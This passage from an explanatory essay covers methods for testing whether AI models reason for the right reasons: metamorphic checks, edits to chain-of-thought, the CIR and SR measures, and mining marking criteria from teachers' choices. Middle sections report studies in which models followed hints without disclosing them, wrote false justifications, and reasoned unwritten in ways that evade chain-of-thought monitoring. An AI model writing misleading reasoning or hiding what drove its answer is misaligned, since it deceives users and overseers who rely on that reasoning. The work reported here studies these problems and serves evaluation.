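The tester could try to rule out programs that always give the same answer by using a relation that requires the answer to change. For example, if the model accepts an applicant, it must refuse her once all her contributions are removed. The program that always answers "eligible" fails this check. But to write the check, the tester has to know that nobody qualifies without contributions, so the right answer for the second applicant is already known and this is an ordinary test. A program that always answers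 "ineligible" would still pass, because it never accepts anyone. Comparing the model's answers with past decisions, as in the first step of rationale evaluation, is easier and would expose both programs.

### Choosing the relation

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that metamorphic testing generally requires knowledge of the problem domain. If some streets in their example are one-way, the shortest routes there and back can differ in length, and a tester who didn't know about the one-way streets would report a bug in a correct program.

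Plausible assumptions about the benefit can also lead to wrong tests. Moving closer to the hospital can make an applicant gain or lose the benefit, depending on whether the spouse is an in-patient, so a test that assumes it never hurts, or never helps, is wrong. Between the ages of 60 and 64, women qualify and men don't, so a tester who assumed that sex is irrelevant would fail a model that had learned the rule perfectly.

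Mistakes of this kind are common. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4 and two other language models, in about 561,000 tests. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of the input caused a violation 11% of the time. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults.

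Roughly two in five alarms were false. Cho and colleagues attribute most of these to the limits of applying such relations to natural language, and found a similar rate in earlier work on other language software. For example, a program that replaces "sick" with "ill" in a teenager's film review may turn praise into a complaint, and a model that classifies both versions correctly will fail the check. A tester who counts violations without reading them will overestimate how many faults a model has.

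Consistency checks need so little knowledge that a tester can use them even in essay marking. She can't state what makes an argument good, but she knows that pasting the same paragraph in twice doesn't make it better. If a model raises the mark when she does this, it has rewarded something other than argument, very probably length. She can also have the model choose the better of two essays, then present them in the opposite order. If it now chooses the other essay, its choice depended on position.

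These relations are weaker than a rationale element because they don't specify what mark any essay should get. They also mostly concern factors that should not affect the output. In Cho and colleagues' catalogue, the most common requirement is that the output stays the same. People can apparently list a domain's irrelevant factors long before they can state the relevant ones, so consistency checks are better suited to catching wrong reasons than to confirming right ones.

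### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

If a model writes a page of reasoning before it gives an essay 62, the tester can also test whether that reasoning affected the mark. Nwadike and colleagues argue that if a model depends on its intermediate steps, changing a step that should matter ought to change the answer in a predictable way. The tester edits the reasoning, has the model finish from the edited version, and compares the new answer with the original. She can plant an error, delete some of the text, or replace it with an argument for a different conclusion, as *RFEval* does.

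Suppose the model wrote that the essay answers the main counterargument, and the tester changes this to say that the essay never mentions it. If the mark drops, the original sentence probably influenced it. If the mark stays at 62, the original sentence may have had no influence. But the model can still read the essay, so it may have disregarded the edited sentence because it is false, as a careful marker would. Deleting the sentence avoids this problem, although the model may then work out the same point again.

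Nwadike and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which substantial edits to a model's reasoning sometimes left its answer unchanged. When that happens, the reasoning is poor evidence of how the model reached the answer.

Another kind of test changes the question rather than the reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

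Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. The objection is fair if the question is whether the written steps helped to produce the answer, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on them. If a lender's model were influenced by an applicant's postcode but wrote only about her income, the written steps might well have led to her refusal, but she wouldn't learn that her postcode had played a part.

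### Can a reader get from the reasoning to the answer?

Reasoning can affect a model's answer and still be too vague for anyone else to follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure these two properties separately in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, and neither measure requires knowing the right answer.

The first is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, which is a word or part of a word, and make the model answer at once. At each cut k they record pₖ, the probability that the model gives to the answer it originally reached. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full text, and average the results over all T cuts:

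CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.2 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. The divergence between 0.2 and 0.9 is about 0.40, using base-2 logarithms. Half of the cuts have this divergence and the rest have zero, so CIR is 0.20. If the probability had been 0.9 from the beginning, CIR would be zero, and the text would look like a justification added afterwards.

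CIR depends on where the important step comes in the text. If the probability jumped to 0.9 after the first tenth of the text, CIR would be only 0.04. A model that solves a problem in its first sentence and then spends a page checking the result would therefore get a low score, even though it needed that sentence.

The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which answers once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. "Multiply the price by the number of tickets" would probably score 0, because the second model can't work out the total without the question. "Each ticket costs £17 and there are four of them" would score 1. SR differs from the sufficiency of highlighted passages, which concerns the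 confidence of the model being evaluated.

Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because reasoning can score 1 with some of its steps missing. SR also doesn't check whether the reasoning is correct. If the tickets really cost £19, a reader who sees only the text will answer £68, and a reader who also sees the question may well follow the text and do the same.

The researchers used both measures to study a popular way of training models to reason, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, separately on each of 40 puzzle tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

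The scores may have been low because the model didn't need to reason in writing on many of these tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained other models to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models scored within about five percentage points of those that wrote out their reasoning, and were slightly ahead on average. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out their reasoning did 18 points better. This is good evidence that the low scores reflected text the model didn't need, and were not merely a quirk of the measures.

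Changes to training can raise low scores. On eight of the tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model on worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. With 64 explanations per task, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them, and SR ended at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Because a model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also used a stricter version that removes any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained.

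These rewards need no answer key, so a developer could use them in an open domain. They would encourage a model to write reasoning that it uses and that others can follow, but neither score depends on whether the reasoning is good.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Tests that edit the written reasoning work best when a model can't solve the problem without writing, but the strongest models increasingly can. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, as described in the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models managed only problems that would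 take about six.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model, which means that the model predicts text more accurately before further training. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Developers have strong reasons to keep improving base models, and OpenAI expects the models' written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring them.

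This makes a low CIR harder to interpret. If a model can mark an essay without writing anything, deleting its written reasoning won't change the mark, whether that reasoning was invented or accurately describes what the model worked out internally. A tester can choose problems too hard for the model to solve without writing, but its behaviour on those may not tell her much about how it marks essays. She can still check whether changing the student's name or repeating a paragraph changes the mark, since those checks depend only on the marks.

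### Faithful, consistent and still bad

A hypothetical model marks essays by counting the different books they cite. For one essay, it writes, "This essay cites eleven books, and each is worth seven marks," and then gives it 77. This is exactly how the model works, and it settles on a mark only after writing down the count.

Changing the student's name doesn't change the mark. Neither does pasting in a paragraph twice, because that adds no new book. Citing one more book never lowers the mark. If a tester changes "eleven" to "four" in the reasoning, the mark falls to 28. Anyone who reads that sentence of the reasoning without seeing the mark can work out what the mark will be.

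The model passes all of these tests, but its reasoning is bad. Any teacher would reject it immediately, even one who has never been able to explain what a good argument is.

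## Can missing rules be recovered from people's judgements?

A teacher who rejects the model that counts books must know something about good argument. If a tester could recover just one piece of this knowledge and state it precisely enough to build test cases, essay marking would change from an open domain to one with partially explicit knowledge. Rationale evaluation could then start with that piece.

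Researchers have tried to recover missing rules by working through cases with experts, by having a language model question people, and by searching records of people's choices for patterns.

### Working through cases with experts

Researchers built the model of Article 6 using ANGELIC, a method for turning a body of law into a hierarchy of factors. *Tackling the Backlog*, by Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues, explains the method and applies it to another of the court's tasks, deciding which applications are admissible. The outcome of the case is at the top of the hierarchy. The issues come next. They are the points someone must establish to win, and the modellers usually find them in the legislation. Below them, abstract factors group the considerations that bear on each issue. The base-level factors, at the bottom, are typical patterns of fact that favour one side.

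Every node in the hierarchy has an ordered list of rules, and these refer only to the nodes directly below it. For example, a simplified list for deciding whether an applicant counts as a victim might be:

1. If the applicant has already had adequate redress, the answer is no.
2. If the applicant is a direct victim, the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise, the answer is no.

The modellers take the rules from statutes and past judgments. The order of the rules reflects which consideration prevailed in earlier cases, and the last rule reflects who has the burden of proof. The modellers then write questions whose answers settle the base-level factors. The admissibility model has 87 nodes and 74 possible questions.

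A hierarchy like this suits rationale evaluation because dedicated test sets require changing the facts under one issue while leaving another satisfied. A tester can do this if the two issues share no factors.

But courts publish their reasons, so the modellers mostly had to organise what judges had already written. A school has only marks and perhaps some comments in the margins. Even in law, the finished hierarchy leaves people to judge how the facts of each case bear on the factors, which Atkinson and colleagues consider intractable to encode by hand for every case.

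Argument-based machine learning needs much less from the expert. Možina, Bench-Capon and others applied it to the hospital-visit benefit in 2005. A program learns rules from decided cases, and the researchers look for a case that the rules get wrong and ask the expert only about that one. If the program would pay an applicant whom the office refused, the expert might reply that she had paid only three contributions. The program must then use this reason in its rule for the case, and it learns the rules again. According to Steging and colleagues, the only error left after six such explanations was a slightly wrong distance threshold. The method also worked well when the researchers deliberately changed the outcomes of some cases.

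The cases to ask people about are the few that an incomplete rule gets wrong. A tester working alone might dismiss them as clerical errors.

This was easy to try with the benefit because each applicant was already recorded as a row of facts, which the expert could refer to when giving reasons. A teacher marking essays, by contrast, might explain a low mark by saying that the essay never answers the objection about working parents. The school's records have no column for that fact, so someone would first have to read all the essays and add it.

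### Having a model ask the questions

A language model can interview people to learn their preferences. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes each, then predicted their answers to new questions. The 388 participants each worked on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented borderline cases for others to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and some of those working on the articles topic labelled examples.

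Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three topics, although the difference for moral reasoning was not statistically significant. People also found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so. For email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but a borderline case showed that he didn't follow this rule, because he accepted an address ending in ".edu".

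A longer interview isn't necessarily better. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten questions about their lives and characters, then three to five more based on their answers. The participants then made 25 decisions in which values conflict. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of these decisions from the full transcripts and 39.2% without any information about the person. Always guessing the most popular answer scored 40.7%.

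The researchers had another model examine the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which didn't show what they would do when two values conflicted. Su and colleagues suggest asking about short scenarios that resemble the decisions. The five-minute interviews may have done better because GPT-4's questions there were about articles, bread and email addresses. For essay marking, a model should probably show teachers two versions of a paragraph rather than ask about their philosophy of education.

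Later systems train the questioner, but their results are hard to apply to experts. *TO-GATE* (2025), for example, uses conversations that GPT-4 generated, and a simulated person has no professional experience to draw out.

Watching what experts do may work better still. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used records of maths lessons in which a young pupil makes a mistake and a tutor replies. GPT-4o compared novice and expert replies and wrote down the steps that the experts seemed to follow. People with no experience of maths tutoring then wrote their own replies. Those who had read GPT-4o's steps came closer to the experts than those who had read guidance based on interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although experienced tutors checked a sample of its scores. The steps mainly described how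 experts communicate, so they may include little about how experts diagnose a mistake.

### Mining criteria from recorded choices

Schools, journals and websites already have large records of people's choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn such a record into a short list of principles in five steps:

1. A language model reads two texts, sees which one a person chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
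2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first text, favours the second, or is irrelevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

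The last step is needed because many proposed principles are useless. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a principle that favours responses engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

The researchers test a list by giving it to a language model and having the model predict choices that were not used to make the list. This can be misleading, because language models already share many common preferences and may predict well without using the principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in one dataset, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. Given principles recovered from 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o correctly predicted 66% of another 65, compared with 27% without the principles. The list must have contained information about the choices, since the model's own preferences favoured the opposite answers.

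The results on ordinary choices are modest. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the method on three datasets with six language models. The recovered principles predicted 64.5% of new choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewriting the weaker principles raised the average to 65.5%.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with the texts instead of the choices. A neural network learns 32 ways in which paired texts tend to differ, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates how much that difference affects a text's chance of being chosen, controlling for length. Across seven datasets, these differences predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Their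 improvement over chance (0.5) was about two thirds of the reward model's.

A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues applied the same original principles in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by taking a majority vote among the principles. The two procedures agreed on only 73.4% of choices, so the decisions evidently depended heavily on how the principles were combined. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace human judges with a list. It is less serious for a tester using a dedicated test set, where only one element varies, because she doesn't need to know how much that element weighs against the others.

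The researchers' other finding, that language models apply the same principle inconsistently, affects her more. When two models both rated a principle as relevant to a pair of texts, they differed more than a quarter of the time on which text it favoured. When the researchers reran a single model, its answer changed about a fifth of the time. A principle that sounds clear can be too vague to determine the right answer to a test case, so people who know the field have to check the cases.

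### From a recovered criterion to a test set

Suppose a school has 2,000 pairs of essays and a record of which essay in each pair a teacher thought was better. A tester looks for principles that explain the choices in 1,500 of the pairs. One she finds is "prefer the essay that answers the objections it raises".

She first checks it on the other 500 pairs. It favours one essay over the other in 200 of them, and the teachers chose that essay in 140, or 70%. Essays that answer objections also tend to be longer, so she looks separately at the 80 pairs in which the favoured essay is the shorter one. The teachers chose it in 52 of these, or 65%, so length can't be the whole explanation.

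She then asks several teachers whether they would defend the principle as a reason for a higher mark. They would, provided that the essay argues for a position and the objection is serious, since rebutting a silly objection earns no credit. The principle with these two conditions added is a candidate rationale element.

Next, she needs pairs of essays that differ only in this element. She takes 60 real essays that answer a serious objection and writes a second version of each. One essay argues that school should start an hour later. It raises the objection that some parents have to leave for work at eight, and replies that the school could open its library early, as it already does during exams. In the second version, the reply is that this objection is unconvincing and the case for a later start remains strong. The new reply doesn't answer the objection, but it is as long as the original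 and sounds just as confident.

Three teachers who had no part in the editing read both versions of each essay, without knowing which is the original, and choose the one that deserves the higher mark. They repeat this a month later with the order reversed, because people often give an answer without having a stable opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in ratings used to train language models, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The tester keeps the 48 pairs on which all three teachers chose the original both times. In most of the other 12, the original was weak too.

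These 48 pairs are a dedicated test set. The tester confirms that the model's marks usually agree with the teachers', then has it mark all 96 essays separately. If it gives the higher mark to the essay with the real answer in 46 of the 48 pairs, it responds to whether an essay answers a serious objection. If it does so in only 25, it mostly ignores this, even if its marks agree closely with the teachers' on ordinary essays. To check that the model isn't just reacting to edited text, she can also reword some of the real answers without changing their content. The marks should stay about the same.

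The pairs show which essay should get the higher mark, but not what either mark should be. A model that takes off one mark for an unanswered objection would pass, even if the teachers would take off ten.

### Is the criterion a bias?

Mining people's judgements finds whatever predicts their choices, including prejudices and lazy habits, so the same search could have produced the rule "prefer the longer essay". Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and it matched people's choices 57.1% of the time in one dataset and 57.7% in another. More worryingly, Movva and colleagues found that responses that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win votes in Chatbot Arena, and the requests that showed this pattern most clearly were often toxic. A tester who turned this preference into a rationale element would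 fail a model for refusing toxic requests.

Someone therefore has to endorse each criterion as a reason. This takes some knowledge of good reasoning, but less than coming up with the criteria would. The teachers didn't have to come up with the principle about objections, only to recognise and correct it.

On its own, though, a person's endorsement of a sentence about their preferences is weak evidence that it helps predict their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed people the preferences a model had inferred from their choices and let them keep or remove each one. For moral dilemmas, this raised the accuracy of the model's later predictions by 4.5 percentage points. For films it didn't improve accuracy, yet people clearly preferred the summaries that took their corrections into account.

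This is why the teachers in the example judge the pairs as well as the principle. If they endorse a principle but don't favour the essays that satisfy it, they may be repeating something they learned in training and no longer apply. If they favour those essays but would be embarrassed to defend the principle, their preference is probably a bias. A criterion should become a rationale element only if it passes both checks. Even then, all the teachers could share a mistaken view of good argument.

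### Is it only a correlate?

A criterion can also predict choices without having influenced them. In one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Three quarters of the people choosing described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the user's request, so people were apparently rejecting these responses because they were irrelevant. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish causes either, and that several different lists may explain the same choices equally well.

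The edited pairs are a good reply to this objection because they test what the teachers reward before they test the model. If able pupils just happened to answer objections as well as do whatever the teachers really reward, then removing the answer to an objection and leaving the rest alone wouldn't change the teachers' choices.

The experiment depends on careful editing. The real reply about the library contains a fact that the empty one lacks, so the teachers may be rewarding detail rather than reasoning. To check this, the tester could write a third version that mentions the library's opening hours but doesn't connect them to the parents' problem. She also needs essays on many topics. A principle that holds for essays about school hours might fail for essays about poetry, just as a dislike of irrelevant remarks about sustainability doesn't tell us how people would judge remarks about sustainability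 in an answer about recycling.

### Do people know their own reasons?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgements, so they give an explanation that seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. If teachers are like these shoppers, a tester who asks them how they mark may collect reasons that played no part in the marking.

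The objection is strongest against interviews about how someone decides. Mining avoids it at the first stage because it uses people's choices rather than their explanations. Choices and explanations also overlap more than the stocking study might suggest. Movva and colleagues had some people's written explanations for their choices, which their method did not use. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the features recovered for the same pair, compared with 33.3% when features were picked at random from those that didn't apply.

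Argument-based machine learning avoids much of the difficulty in another way. An expert who says that an applicant should have been refused because she had paid only three contributions is making a claim about the applicant, and that claim can be right whatever led the expert to the judgement. Similarly, answering a serious objection can be a good reason for a higher mark, as the teachers' principle holds, even if the teacher who says so gave the mark for neat handwriting.

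That reply has a drawback when experts judge better than they explain, as the study of maths tutors suggests they sometimes do. The reasons they state may all be good and still leave out much of what makes their judgements worth copying. A tester who relied only on interviews would miss what they left out, so she should also analyse the teachers' choices and ask them to endorse or reject whatever she finds.
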